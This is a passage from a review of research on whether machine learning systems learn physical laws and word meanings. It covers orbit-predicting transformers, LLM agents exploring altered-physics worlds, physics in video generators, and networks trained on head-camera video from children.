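The evidence for this is incomplete. Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by its results on the same 50 test sets, which makes the correlation look better than it would on new ones. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. The narrow data also cannot explain the failure on 10,000 simulated systems, because the stars' masses did vary in those.

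A probe also does not show that the transformer used the force to predict orbits. The network that Liu and colleagues trained on long histories encoded both the ellipse and, less precisely, the force. Finding out which one it uses would require changing one of them inside the network.

### A network built around forces

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law of gravity from the positions of 31 bodies in the solar system, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, at half-hour intervals over 33 years. They trained their model on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three. The positions came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates them from a model of gravity fitted to observations. They are therefore less noisy than real measurements, and they follow Newton's law partly because NASA used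 it to calculate them.

For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small neural network calculates a force from the displacement between the two bodies and a learned number for each. This force acts on one body, and an equal and opposite force acts on the other. The program adds the forces on each body and divides the total by that body's learned number to predict its acceleration. Training adjusts the network and the learned numbers until the predicted accelerations match the recorded ones.

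Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the small network. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, Newton's law had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. It predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The learned numbers differed from the true masses by an average of 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and trained the numbers again.

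The errors were largest for bodies that have little effect on others. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid barely disturb anything in the data. Lemos and colleagues call such masses "unidentifiable". The planets' masses could not be recovered from the simulated orbits for the same reason.

One can fairly object that a network like this already contains much of the answer. Its design assumes that bodies act on each other in pairs, that the forces are equal and opposite (Newton's third law), and that acceleration is force divided by mass (his second law). The network also learned from random rotations of the training data that no direction in space is special, and the formula search received the distance between the bodies as an input. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions.

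But the data supplied the masses, the strength of gravity and the way the force depends on distance. The assumptions specify none of these, and the same network could have represented a force that falls as 1/r or 1/r³, or one that grows with distance. People did supply the concept of force, which was a large part of Newton's achievement. A stricter test of the objection would be to train the same network on simulated planets that obey a different law. If it still returned 1/r², the design would be producing the answer.

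The network that succeeded and the transformer that failed differed in their data and objectives as well as in their built-in physics, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the physics. Lemos and colleagues trained their network on precise displacements and accelerations, while the transformer was trained to predict rounded positions and received no accelerations.

### Language models that run their own experiments

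Recent language models can test hypotheses by choosing what to measure, which is impossible with a fixed record of orbits. Their training data also includes a great deal of physics, so researchers test them on simulated worlds with altered laws that they can't recall from training. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a limited number of observations of simulated gravitational systems, some with altered physics, and the tasks were difficult for the agents tested.

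*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 22 such worlds. Each model could run several rounds of experiments, in which it placed particles in a world and received noisy measurements of their positions and velocities. It then had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted how new particles would move. To pass, it needed both accurate predictions and a score of at least 9 out of 10 for its explanation, which another language model graded against a rubric written by experts.

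The strongest models passed about half the worlds. They consistently failed when the law involved something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. Here too, the model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations.

The choice of experiments affects whether the data can determine the law. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a world from this benchmark in which the force slowly alternates between attraction and repulsion. A model that runs only short experiments at the start of the simulation could collect data consistent with a constant force, and no analysis of those measurements would reveal the reversal.

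The instructions in *DiscoverPhysics* tell the models to look for a law and warn them that it may be unfamiliar. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let twelve language models explore simulated rooms containing balls and boxes, without a task or any hint that the physics might be unusual. One physical law was altered in 14 of the 15 rooms. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered law correctly and support it with experiments.

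GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, succeeded in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models never did. Claude Opus 5 also stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, but never with enough evidence. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured Astra. When the researchers told Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose to 28.6%. They made both changes at once, so the experiment does not show which one helped.

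Astra's reports were nearly always consistent with its evidence, but they often left the law incomplete. In one room, it established that two red balls attracted each other but did not work out how the attraction changed with distance. It typically stopped after about 40 of the 100 available turns, and raising the limit to 500 did not change this.

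## Physical laws from video of moving objects

The networks that predicted orbits received each planet's position as numbers. A system that learns from video receives only pixels, so it has to work out where the objects are as well as how they move. Companies often promote video generators as "world models", on the theory that predicting how a scene will continue requires some grasp of physics. Researchers have tested this theory by measuring the motion in generated videos and by looking for physical information inside the models.

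### What video models are trained to predict

Most current video generators are diffusion models. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses each training video into a smaller array of numbers, z. The training program mixes z with random noise ε, for instance as (1 − σ)z + σε, where σ ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The diffusion model receives this mixture, usually with a text description or the video's first frame, and estimates ε − z, the noise minus the compressed video. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same request with a different seed gives a different video.

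This objective rewards a close match to the compressed video, so physics matters only as far as it changes the picture. The incentive to learn physics can still be strong. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the inputs determine what happens next, the best possible estimate follows the dynamics of the training videos.

V-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive model from Meta, does not generate video. An encoder turns the visible parts of a video into vectors, and a second network uses these to predict the vectors of the parts hidden from the encoder. The correct vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which receives the whole video. Because the model is trained to predict vectors rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves on a tree.

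### Imitating the nearest training video

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos. One set showed a ball moving at constant speed, another showed two balls colliding, and a third showed a ball flying sideways and falling. The models received the first three frames, which show how fast each ball is moving. All balls had the same density, so their size revealed their mass. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

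Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the models were almost perfect. For constant motion, a model with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012. Measuring speeds in the simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce out-of-range error, which for a smaller model was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

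Kang and colleagues trained a video model on balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, with nothing in between. When the opening frames showed a ball at a middle speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two trained ranges, instead of keeping its speed as the law of inertia requires. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, it handled unseen combinations of speeds well if trained combinations surrounded them, but made large errors outside the trained range.

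Kang and colleagues call this *case-based* generalization, meaning that the model continues a new video by imitating the most similar training example. In another test, they trained a model on fast balls, with speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and added mirror images so that balls moved in both directions. Slow balls then sometimes reversed direction right after the opening frames, which never happened without the mirror images. The researchers suggest that the mirrored training videos were the closest match. But a ball moving right at a speed of 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so velocity alone cannot explain that match.

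They also tested which features matter most when the model matches a new video to its training examples. One model was trained only on red balls and blue squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square, and it turned red squares into red balls. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so colour took priority over shape. Similar comparisons of other pairs of features ranked colour first, followed by size, speed and shape.

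The training videos in this experiment are equally consistent with the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that blue objects are square. People prefer the first rule because they have seen many objects, but these models were trained only on the simulations. The result shows an inductive bias towards colour, but a model trained on more varied videos might behave differently.

### Filmed experiments

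Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested generators trained on ordinary video. They filmed 66 scenes, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, twice each from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. Each generator had to produce the last five seconds of a video from up to the first three seconds, or from only the final frame of those three seconds if it accepted a single image.

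The resulting benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the real and generated videos, and measures how much their pixels differ. A score of 100 means that a generated video matches the real one as well as two recordings of the same scene match each other. The best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 and OpenAI's Sora 10.0.

Sora's videos nevertheless looked the most realistic. When a language model tried to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to chance, but up to 86.9% of the time for other generators. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score, although eight models are too few to rule out a correlation. Sora also lost points for cutting to a different shot, which breaks no law of physics. Other errors were physically impossible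 events, such as a Runway Gen 3 video in which a burning match touched water and a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire.

*Apple-π* (2026) tested newer generators, including Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1, on 400 videos of standard mechanics problems. The first frame of each video has the relevant quantities, such as mass and initial speed, printed next to the objects. The models had to copy these quantities, choose the right formula from four options and write it out, and generate the motion. The benchmark scores each task from 0 to 1, partly using a language model as a judge. The overall score also includes two tasks not shown here: isolating the objects and drawing the scene at a given moment.

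| Model | Copying quantities | Choosing the formula | Generating the motion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.597 | 0.478 | 0.315 | 0.473 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.923 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.373 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.408 | 0.325 | 0.160 | 0.313 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.645 | 0.009 | 0.149 | 0.267 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.230 | 0.027 | 0.155 | 0.177 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.406 | 0.704 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.405 | 0.699 |

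The last two models generate images rather than video, so they produced a few still frames of the motion. Their scores in that column are therefore not strictly comparable with the others.

The formula scores are weak evidence of whether a video model follows a law, because a model could produce perfect parabolas without being able to write an equation. The motion scores are better evidence, and even the highest was low. Models scored low partly because they did not connect the printed quantities with the objects. In one example, a model kept the arrow showing the initial velocity but moved the object in the wrong direction. Most models also scored lower when a problem combined several laws, such as when an object slid down a slope and then flew off the end.

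### Asking for a different gravity

In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured one physical quantity at a time, whereas a benchmark score combines many kinds of error. They asked three open video generators for simple scenes with different values of gravity, friction, bounciness and other quantities. They conveyed these values mostly through text prompts, such as ones that set the scene on the Moon or Jupiter. A program tracked the object in each generated video and fitted the formula for that kind of motion to its path. For example, the curvature of a falling ball's path gives the strength of gravity in the video. On videos from a simulator, the program recovered the true values almost exactly.

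The requested gravity had no detectable effect on generated videos. With one seed, the generator CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 metres per second squared whether the request was 5 or 15. With another seed, it produced about 7.1 every time. The paths fitted the formula well, so the motion followed the right form of law. CogVideoX and another generator, DynamiCrafter, also made balls bounce with almost no loss of energy, whatever bounciness the prompt specified.

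Gravity that depends on the seed isn't necessarily a mistake. A disk on a plain background gives little clue to its real size, so a wide range of accelerations across the screen is plausible, and a good generator might use a different one for each seed. But for any given seed, requesting stronger gravity should make the disk fall faster.

This pattern does not match case-based imitation either. If a generator copied the nearest value from its training data, requests for very strong gravity should all produce the strongest gravity common in that data. Khanbayov and Kurban tested that prediction and the idea that a generator falls back on one default value. Neither predicted the measured values in any of the eight combinations of model and quantity with enough data. The seed clearly determined the value in five of the eight.

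The evidence covers only part of what the study was meant to measure, because in 10 of the 18 combinations no video had motion that the program could fit. The three generators are also older than those in *Apple-π*. For gravity, the results rule out that any of the three models responded fully to the request, but they don't rule out a weak response from two of them. The third, LTX-Video, mostly left the disk hanging near its starting position.

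Khanbayov and Kurban also had a vision-language model rate how plausible each video looked. It gave the highest mark to a video that dissolved into texture noise and the lowest to one that showed a clean fall. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge need to check its ratings against measured motion.

### Physical information inside the models

A model's videos may break a law even though its activations contain information about that law. Researchers first looked for such information in V-JEPA, using a method from developmental psychology. Infants tend to look longer at impossible events, such as an object that disappears behind a screen, and psychologists take this as a sign that the infants expected something else. Instead of looking time, researchers measure the difference between the vectors V-JEPA predicts and those it later computes from the video. If the difference is larger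 for an impossible event than for a matching possible one, the model has in effect identified the impossible one.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Garrido and colleagues to report that, by this test, V-JEPA distinguishes possible from impossible videos with high accuracy. IntPhys, one of the standard collections, has videos in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. IntPhys 2, a 2025 follow-up, uses the same method in more complex scenes. Comparing pairs is easier than judging a single video. A cluttered scene may be hard to predict even when nothing impossible happens, but both videos in a pair have the same clutter, so its effect cancels out.

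Esmati and colleagues looked for the same information in three diffusion models, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX. A diffusion model normally turns noise into video, so it has no activations for an existing video. The researchers therefore ran the process backwards, from a benchmark video to noise, and trained linear probes to tell from the resulting activations whether a single video was possible. Averaged over layers and two benchmarks, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for WAN and 71.36% for one version of V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA's successor. At WAN's best layer, accuracy reached 88.9%. Averaging over layers favours models that spread the information across many layers, so the comparison between WAN and V-JEPA 2 is less certain than the result for WAN.

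Linear probes did no better than chance on the compressed videos before the diffusion model processed them. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the compressed videos carry no physical signal, but the data processing inequality implies that the information must already have been present in them. The diffusion model only made it usable for a linear probe.

The probes are weaker evidence about physical laws than their accuracy suggests. They were trained on labelled examples of a few kinds of impossible event, and detecting that an object has vanished is a different task from calculating where a ball will land. In another test, with falling balls from the simulations by Kang and colleagues, probes recovered the initial speed with an R² of 0.88 for WAN and at least 0.99 for the other two models. But the models had received the entire video, which already showed the motion, so this is closer to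 measurement than to prediction.

According to the paper's subtitle, diffusion models "know more than they show". For the failures in generated videos, the paper relies on earlier work such as that of Kang and colleagues, who used different and much smaller models. *PHYSWEEP* comes closer to the needed comparison, since it tested versions of CogVideoX and LTX and found that their videos did not reflect the gravity requested. Still, failing to reproduce Jupiter's gravity on request is a different failure from making an object vanish. A stricter test would compare what a probe can read about one law from one model with what that same model generates.

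Esmati and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They added noise to the output of one layer at a time during generation, then used the probes to check whether the resulting video seemed less plausible. In WAN, noise reduced plausibility most when added to early layers, while the probes worked best on later ones. But noise disturbs everything a layer carries, so the test cannot show that the model relies on the particular information the probes detect.

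### A lamp in an earthquake

The strongest evidence that video generators can learn physical laws comes from Li and colleagues. They took six generators already trained on large collections of video and fine-tuned them on 5,206 simulated videos of a hanging lamp in an earthquake. Given the first frame and the ceiling's movement, each generator had to produce 12 seconds of the lamp's motion. Before fine-tuning, none produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. Afterwards, the best generator, Wan, was tested on 400 unseen cases. Its average error in the lamp's position was 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of one pixel.

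Most of the motion consists of small, simple swings, so a small average error does not show which laws a generator follows. Li and colleagues therefore tested three effects that require increasingly exact mechanics to reproduce.

1. A hanging object swings most when the ceiling shakes at the object's own natural frequency. All six generators reproduced this resonance.
2. A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so the lamp has to rise at both ends of its swing. Five of the six reproduced the rise closely enough.
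3. Large swings take longer than small ones. Five of the six reproduced this if they first received two seconds of the swing.

For the third effect, the period of a pendulum that swings out to an angle θ (in radians) is approximately

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period for very small swings. With the full formula, a pendulum one metre long takes 2.01 seconds for a small swing and 2.15 seconds for a swing of 60 degrees. In the training videos, this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and only about 1% of the two-second clips had swings of more than 45 degrees.

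The generators might have copied the period from the two seconds of video they received. To check, the researchers replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but whose period did not depend on its size. The generators still made large swings take longer, though the effect was slightly weaker. They also responded correctly to changes that no training video contained. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking after six seconds, Wan followed 60 of 63 changes accurately.

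These results conflict with case-based imitation. The training lamps were between 0.81 and 1.51 metres long. A generator that imitated the nearest case would give objects of 0.70 and 1.76 metres the periods of the shortest and longest training lamps, an error of 14 to 17% in length. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, and all of its estimates lay outside the training range in the correct direction.

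Prior training probably explains much of the difference from the earlier study. Li and colleagues trained two other models on the same lamp videos, but without prior training on large video collections. On familiar kinds of video, these models had about half Wan's error. But they got lengths outside the training range on the correct side in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. When the first frame showed three objects, they merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had always been in training. Kang and colleagues also trained models from scratch. The two studies also differed in how far they tested extrapolation, since a lamp 17% longer than any in training is a milder test than a ball at less than half the lowest training speed.

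This study and *Apple-π* both tested versions of Wan and HunyuanVideo, which scored about 0.15 for motion in *Apple-π*. In this study, a few thousand videos that isolate one kind of motion were enough to teach them a good deal about it, though only for hanging objects filmed from the side, mostly on a black background. Wan also gave the right timing for a photograph of a real lamp. A low score on a general benchmark therefore doesn't show that a generator can't learn mechanics.

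### Why generated videos break physical laws

The failures have at least three possible causes, each needing a different remedy. The training objective may put too much weight on appearance, the relevant quantity may not vary in the training videos, or the first frame may not determine the outcome.

The first explanation is plausible for brief events. Li and colleagues also trained Wan on a block that rocks on the floor and loses speed each time it strikes the ground. In the generated videos, the block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have. The compressed training videos preserved the full slowdown, so the information was available, but an impact is so short that getting it wrong adds little to the squared error. Yet the lengthening of large swings also contributed very little to the error, and five generators learned it. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the lengthening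 affects every cycle of a swing, while an impact is over almost at once. The objective can therefore make a law harder to learn, but a model can still learn a law that has only a small effect on the picture.

Narrow training data explains most of the failures that Kang and colleagues found, since the opening frames determined the outcome and the same models did well within the trained range. Variety helped in a separate experiment with falling and colliding objects. Each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. The largest model made physically implausible videos in 67% of tests on new combinations after training on 6 combinations, and in 10% after training on 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But even with the smaller set, the model made almost no errors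 on combinations it had trained on.

The same explanation fits the ignored requests for gravity. Nearly all real video comes from the Earth, so a generator has few examples from which to learn how the word "Jupiter" should change a fall. Li and colleagues found something similar when they gave each generator the length of the lamp as a number. The first frame always showed the length too, so the number was redundant. When the researchers changed the number by an amount that should have changed the period by 17%, the period in Wan's videos changed by only about 0.3%. The generators would have had to use the number if it had been the only thing in the training set that revealed the length.

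The third explanation, which concerns the test more than the model, is that the input may not determine what happens next. Suppose a ball rolls into an identical-looking ball at rest, and the collision is perfectly elastic. If the balls have the same mass, the second moves off at the speed the first had before the collision. If the second is three times as heavy, it moves off at half that speed. One frame shows neither the masses nor the initial speed, so even a generator that modeled mechanics perfectly could not determine the outcome from it. Kang and colleagues found cases where the outcome depended on whether a ball was about one pixel too wide for a gap.

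On Physics-IQ, VideoPoet scored 20.3 when given one frame and 29.5 when given several, while Lumiere rose from 19.0 to 23.0. Missing information about motion therefore accounts for some of the low scores, but clearly not all. *Apple-π* removes much of the uncertainty by printing the quantities on the first frame, and the generators still did poorly. Giving Veo 3.1 the same quantities as text made little difference, so trouble reading the labels probably doesn't explain its poor results.

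In the lamp experiments, it is harder to tell whether the generator failed because the input lacked the lamp's full state or because the training data was too narrow. When Li and colleagues released the lamp from 60 degrees and supplied only a single frame, HunyuanVideo left it motionless in mid-air. When they supplied two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, the lamp swung normally, and large swings took longer, as they should. So the generator had acquired the law but could not apply it from one frame. A single frame does not show whether a lamp is moving, but every training video began with the lamp at rest, so a generator that had learned this convention could have predicted the swing. However, no training video showed a lamp at rest at such an angle. Fine-tuning on lamps released from many angles would show whether this gap in the training data was the only cause of the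 failure.

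## Word meanings from a camera worn by a child

Generators learned a good deal about pendulums from a few thousand videos of a hanging lamp. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found the company AMI, expects machines to learn much more from video. He argues that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works, and that children learn this mostly by watching. He supports the argument with a count of bytes.

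### Bytes seen and bytes read

According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need about 400,000 years to read. He says a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, they have carried about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in that time.

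In a podcast interview, LeCun gave an earlier version of the argument in which vision provides about 50 times as much data as text. He assumed that vision takes in 20 megabytes a second, which gives about 10¹⁵ bytes, compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes these figures and checks them against an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both. LeCun draws much the same conclusion from a ratio of 50 as from a ratio of 1, so it can't depend much on the exact count.

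Many of these bytes add little information because they are predictable from the others, as with the frames of the falling apple. A child's two eyes see nearly the same scene, and each moment looks much like the one before. The post's author thinks the information content is probably orders of magnitude lower.

However, text can be compressed too, and ordinary programs shrink English to perhaps a third or a quarter of its size. They shrink video far more, often to less than a hundredth, but the retina already compresses what the eye receives, since about a hundred million light receptors in each eye feed only about a million nerve fibres. It is unclear how the two totals would compare after the best possible compression.

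LeCun accepts that video is redundant, and says this redundancy makes self-supervised learning possible. Suppose two neighbouring frames take 1,000,000 bits each to describe separately, but only 1,100,000 bits to describe together. Their mutual information is then 900,000 bits, and a network can learn to predict one frame from the other. If all the pixels were independent, the video would contain as many bits as possible, but there would be nothing to learn from it.

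He is right, but his point weakens the comparison of bytes. A film of a blank wall is even more redundant than a film of a kitchen, yet a learner gets less from it. Neither the number of bytes nor their redundancy measures how much a learner can get from the data.

Later frames of a video show the effects of gravity and the solidity of objects, and LeCun's V-JEPA models learn from such frames without labels. But nothing in a picture of a ball shows that English speakers call it "ball", so the learner also needs to hear the word at a moment when they can connect it to the ball.

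### Sixty-one hours from one child

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how many word meanings a network could learn from one child's experience. They used 61 hours of recordings from *SAYCam*, a collection of videos from cameras that three children wore on their heads. The recordings came from one child, known as S, between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and covered about 1% of the time S was awake in that period. The training set paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

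The network learned by *contrastive learning*, which trains it to match each frame with the words spoken at the time.

1. A vision encoder turns each frame into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. The researchers had already trained most of this encoder on S's video alone, without any words.
2. A language encoder gives every word a vector of the same length and averages the vectors of the words in each utterance.
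3. The program takes a batch of N frames with their N utterances and calculates the similarity sᵢⱼ between every frame i and every utterance j, including the mismatched ones.
4. For each frame, it converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to one.
5. Training adjusts the vectors to make the correct utterance more probable and the others less so. It does the same in the other direction, from utterances to frames.

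In the direction from frames to utterances, the quantity that training reduces is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where τ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. A later version of the network used τ = 0.07. If a frame has a similarity of 0.5 to its own utterance and 0.3 and 0.1 to two others, the correct utterance gets a probability of 94%. If all three similarities are equal, it gets a third.

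The network learns without being given a list of objects. The vector for "ball" moves towards pictures of balls because the frames that accompany the word have balls in common. A word like "the" accompanies frames of almost every kind, so it does little to distinguish one frame from another.

Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four images, and it chose the image most similar to the word. One set of images came from S's videos and covered 22 concepts. A harder set had photographs of 64 kinds of object on white backgrounds, much like the pictures psychologists show to infants. The table shows the percentage of correct choices; random guessing would average 25%.

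| Model | S's videos | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on S's video and speech | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Same, with frames and utterances randomly re-paired | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Same, with an untrained vision encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled images | 81.6 | 90.7 |

CLIP is a contrastive network trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Its small lead over the child's network on S's videos makes the child's network look better than it is. CLIP was almost perfect on the clear photographs, so its errors on the videos probably come largely from frames that are blurred or show several of the named things at once. A network that can identify the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score 25 + 75k percent. By that measure, the child's network could identify about 49% of the answers on S's videos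 but only 13% on the new photographs.

The classifier in the last row used the vision encoder trained on S's video, but learned from thousands of labelled frames instead of speech. It scored 81.6%, so the encoder's activations already separated most of the 22 concepts, but the network lacked a reliable connection between those concepts and words. The classifier still scored 65.9% when trained with 1% of the labels, and Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled example is worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

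The network learned words for things that looked similar from picture to picture, such as "car" and "crib", but had trouble with "toy" and "hand". Toys vary a great deal, and people mostly said "hand" while S was playing with sand, so the network also associated that word with sand. This association was a shortcut, like the hospital markers on X-rays, and little in the recorded speech would have corrected it.

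The vocabulary closely followed one child's surroundings. For example, the images nearest to the word "stairs" formed two groups, wooden stairs indoors and blue stairs outdoors.

### More hours and more children

The study did not establish whether its result depended on choosing S. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, automatically transcribed the recordings of all three children, producing about 266,000 utterances. On the videos Vong and colleagues had used, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 56.9% with automatic transcripts, although the network also had a different vision encoder. Training on entirely different videos of S gave 57.1%, so the network had not just memorised frames similar to those in the test. Using all of S's recordings, about 3.5 times as much data, raised accuracy to 63.2%.

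On a new test with 41 concepts, the best networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The child with the lowest score often heard the parents discuss things that were out of view. Measured with CLIP, only 4.4% of that child's frames clearly matched what someone was saying, compared with 7.6% of S's. A more powerful language encoder made little difference. On the photographs with white backgrounds, networks trained on S's data scored 36 to 37%, and those trained on the other two children's data scored only 30% and 28%.

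*The BabyView dataset* (2024) introduced a larger collection of sharper video, with 868 hours from 31 families. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained a contrastive and a generative network on BabyView and on three other datasets of roughly equal size. They tested the networks on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, with two choices per question, so guessing would score 50%. The alignment score uses CLIP to measure how much better the true pairs of images and words match than randomly shuffled pairs, from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation.

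| Training data | Alignment | Contrastive network (%) | Generative network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Ego4D (adults' wearable cameras) | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| HowTo (instructional video) | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| COCO-MC (images with captions) | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The contrastive network trained on BabyView scored 53.4% on nouns and adjectives alone. After correction for guessing, its score was about 7%, close to what the SAYCam networks scored on new photographs. The larger dataset therefore did not produce word meanings that carry over well to unfamiliar images.

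To test whether alignment caused the difference, Lin and colleagues shuffled some of the captions in COCO-MC. The contrastive network's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% with half the captions shuffled, to 61.2% with three quarters, and to 48.8% with all of them. This kind of learning therefore needs words that match the images. But with only a quarter of the captions correct, the network still scored much higher than it did with BabyView, so either far fewer than a quarter of BabyView's utterances match the picture, or something else about the recordings also makes learning harder. The recordings are often blurred, for example, and their utterances are half as long as the captions.

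Lin and colleagues see a paradox here because infants learn language from similar experience, but infants have had more of it by the time they learn words. BabyView's 868 hours are about three months of waking life at ten hours a day, and infants start connecting words with objects at 6 to 9 months. At 18 to 24 months, after about 5,500 to 7,300 waking hours, children understand about 300 words on average. A near-chance score after 863 hours is therefore weak evidence that children get more from each hour.

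The comparison with CLIP is better evidence of a gap. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At six words an utterance, the average in S's transcripts, a child hears at most about 2.3 million utterances by the age of two. CLIP was trained on over 170 times that many image-text pairs. But it also learned to recognise many more things than a toddler can, so the figure does not measure how many pairs it would have needed to learn a toddler's vocabulary.

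### A design that works on children's video

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* that, even when no words are involved, standard self-supervised vision methods do much worse when trained on video from cameras worn by children than on curated images such as ImageNet. Their own design closes much of this gap for some visual tasks.

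The network receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches of a second frame, recorded 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and has to predict the whole second frame. The visible patches don't show enough of what the objects look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame and use the patches to infer how the objects and the camera have moved.

Once the network is trained, a program extracts answers by changing the input slightly and comparing the network's predictions. To outline a cup, for instance, the program shifts one small patch of the cup and checks which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. Those pixels belong to the cup. The program measures distance by comparing images from two viewpoints, as people do with their two eyes.

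A network trained only on BabyView's 868 hours of video tracked moving points about as well as networks trained for that task with labels. It judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and outlined objects about as well as some networks trained on human annotations. Training on 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* examines whether the slow, stable scenes of early infancy prepare a learner for faster ones later. The order seems to matter little, at least for this design, which performed about as well when it received the child's clips once in random order as in order of age.

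The design mattered more than the amount of video. Performance fell substantially when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames. It also fell when they kept the original network but extracted its answers by the usual method of matching similar activations, even though the activations contained the same information.

The physics test was fairly easy. It showed a hand pushing or lifting objects for a fraction of a second, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was. People also designed the procedures for extracting each answer, though Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given children something equivalent.

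The network did not learn any words. Every second frame shows the correct answer to the prediction task, whereas people only occasionally name what is in view. This design therefore improves what a network can learn from the video, but does not solve the problem of connecting the video to language.

### Why children may learn more from the same scenes

A head camera records what is in front of a child but not which part the child looks at. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes eye-tracking research in which infants who heard an object's name picked out one object rather than looking around at many. This leaves far fewer candidates for the word's meaning than a whole frame does. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used eye-tracking data from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers to compare training images centred on a toddler's gaze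 with images that followed random eye movements or none. It concludes that the toddlers' gaze helps a network learn about objects. The camera captures some of this benefit, because 80% of children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the image, according to *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025).

Children can also choose what to pick up and approach. The network trained on S's recordings benefited indirectly from S's choices but could make none of its own. A child who confuses "hand" with "sand" can hold up a clean hand and hear what a parent calls it, which creates the example that the recordings lacked.

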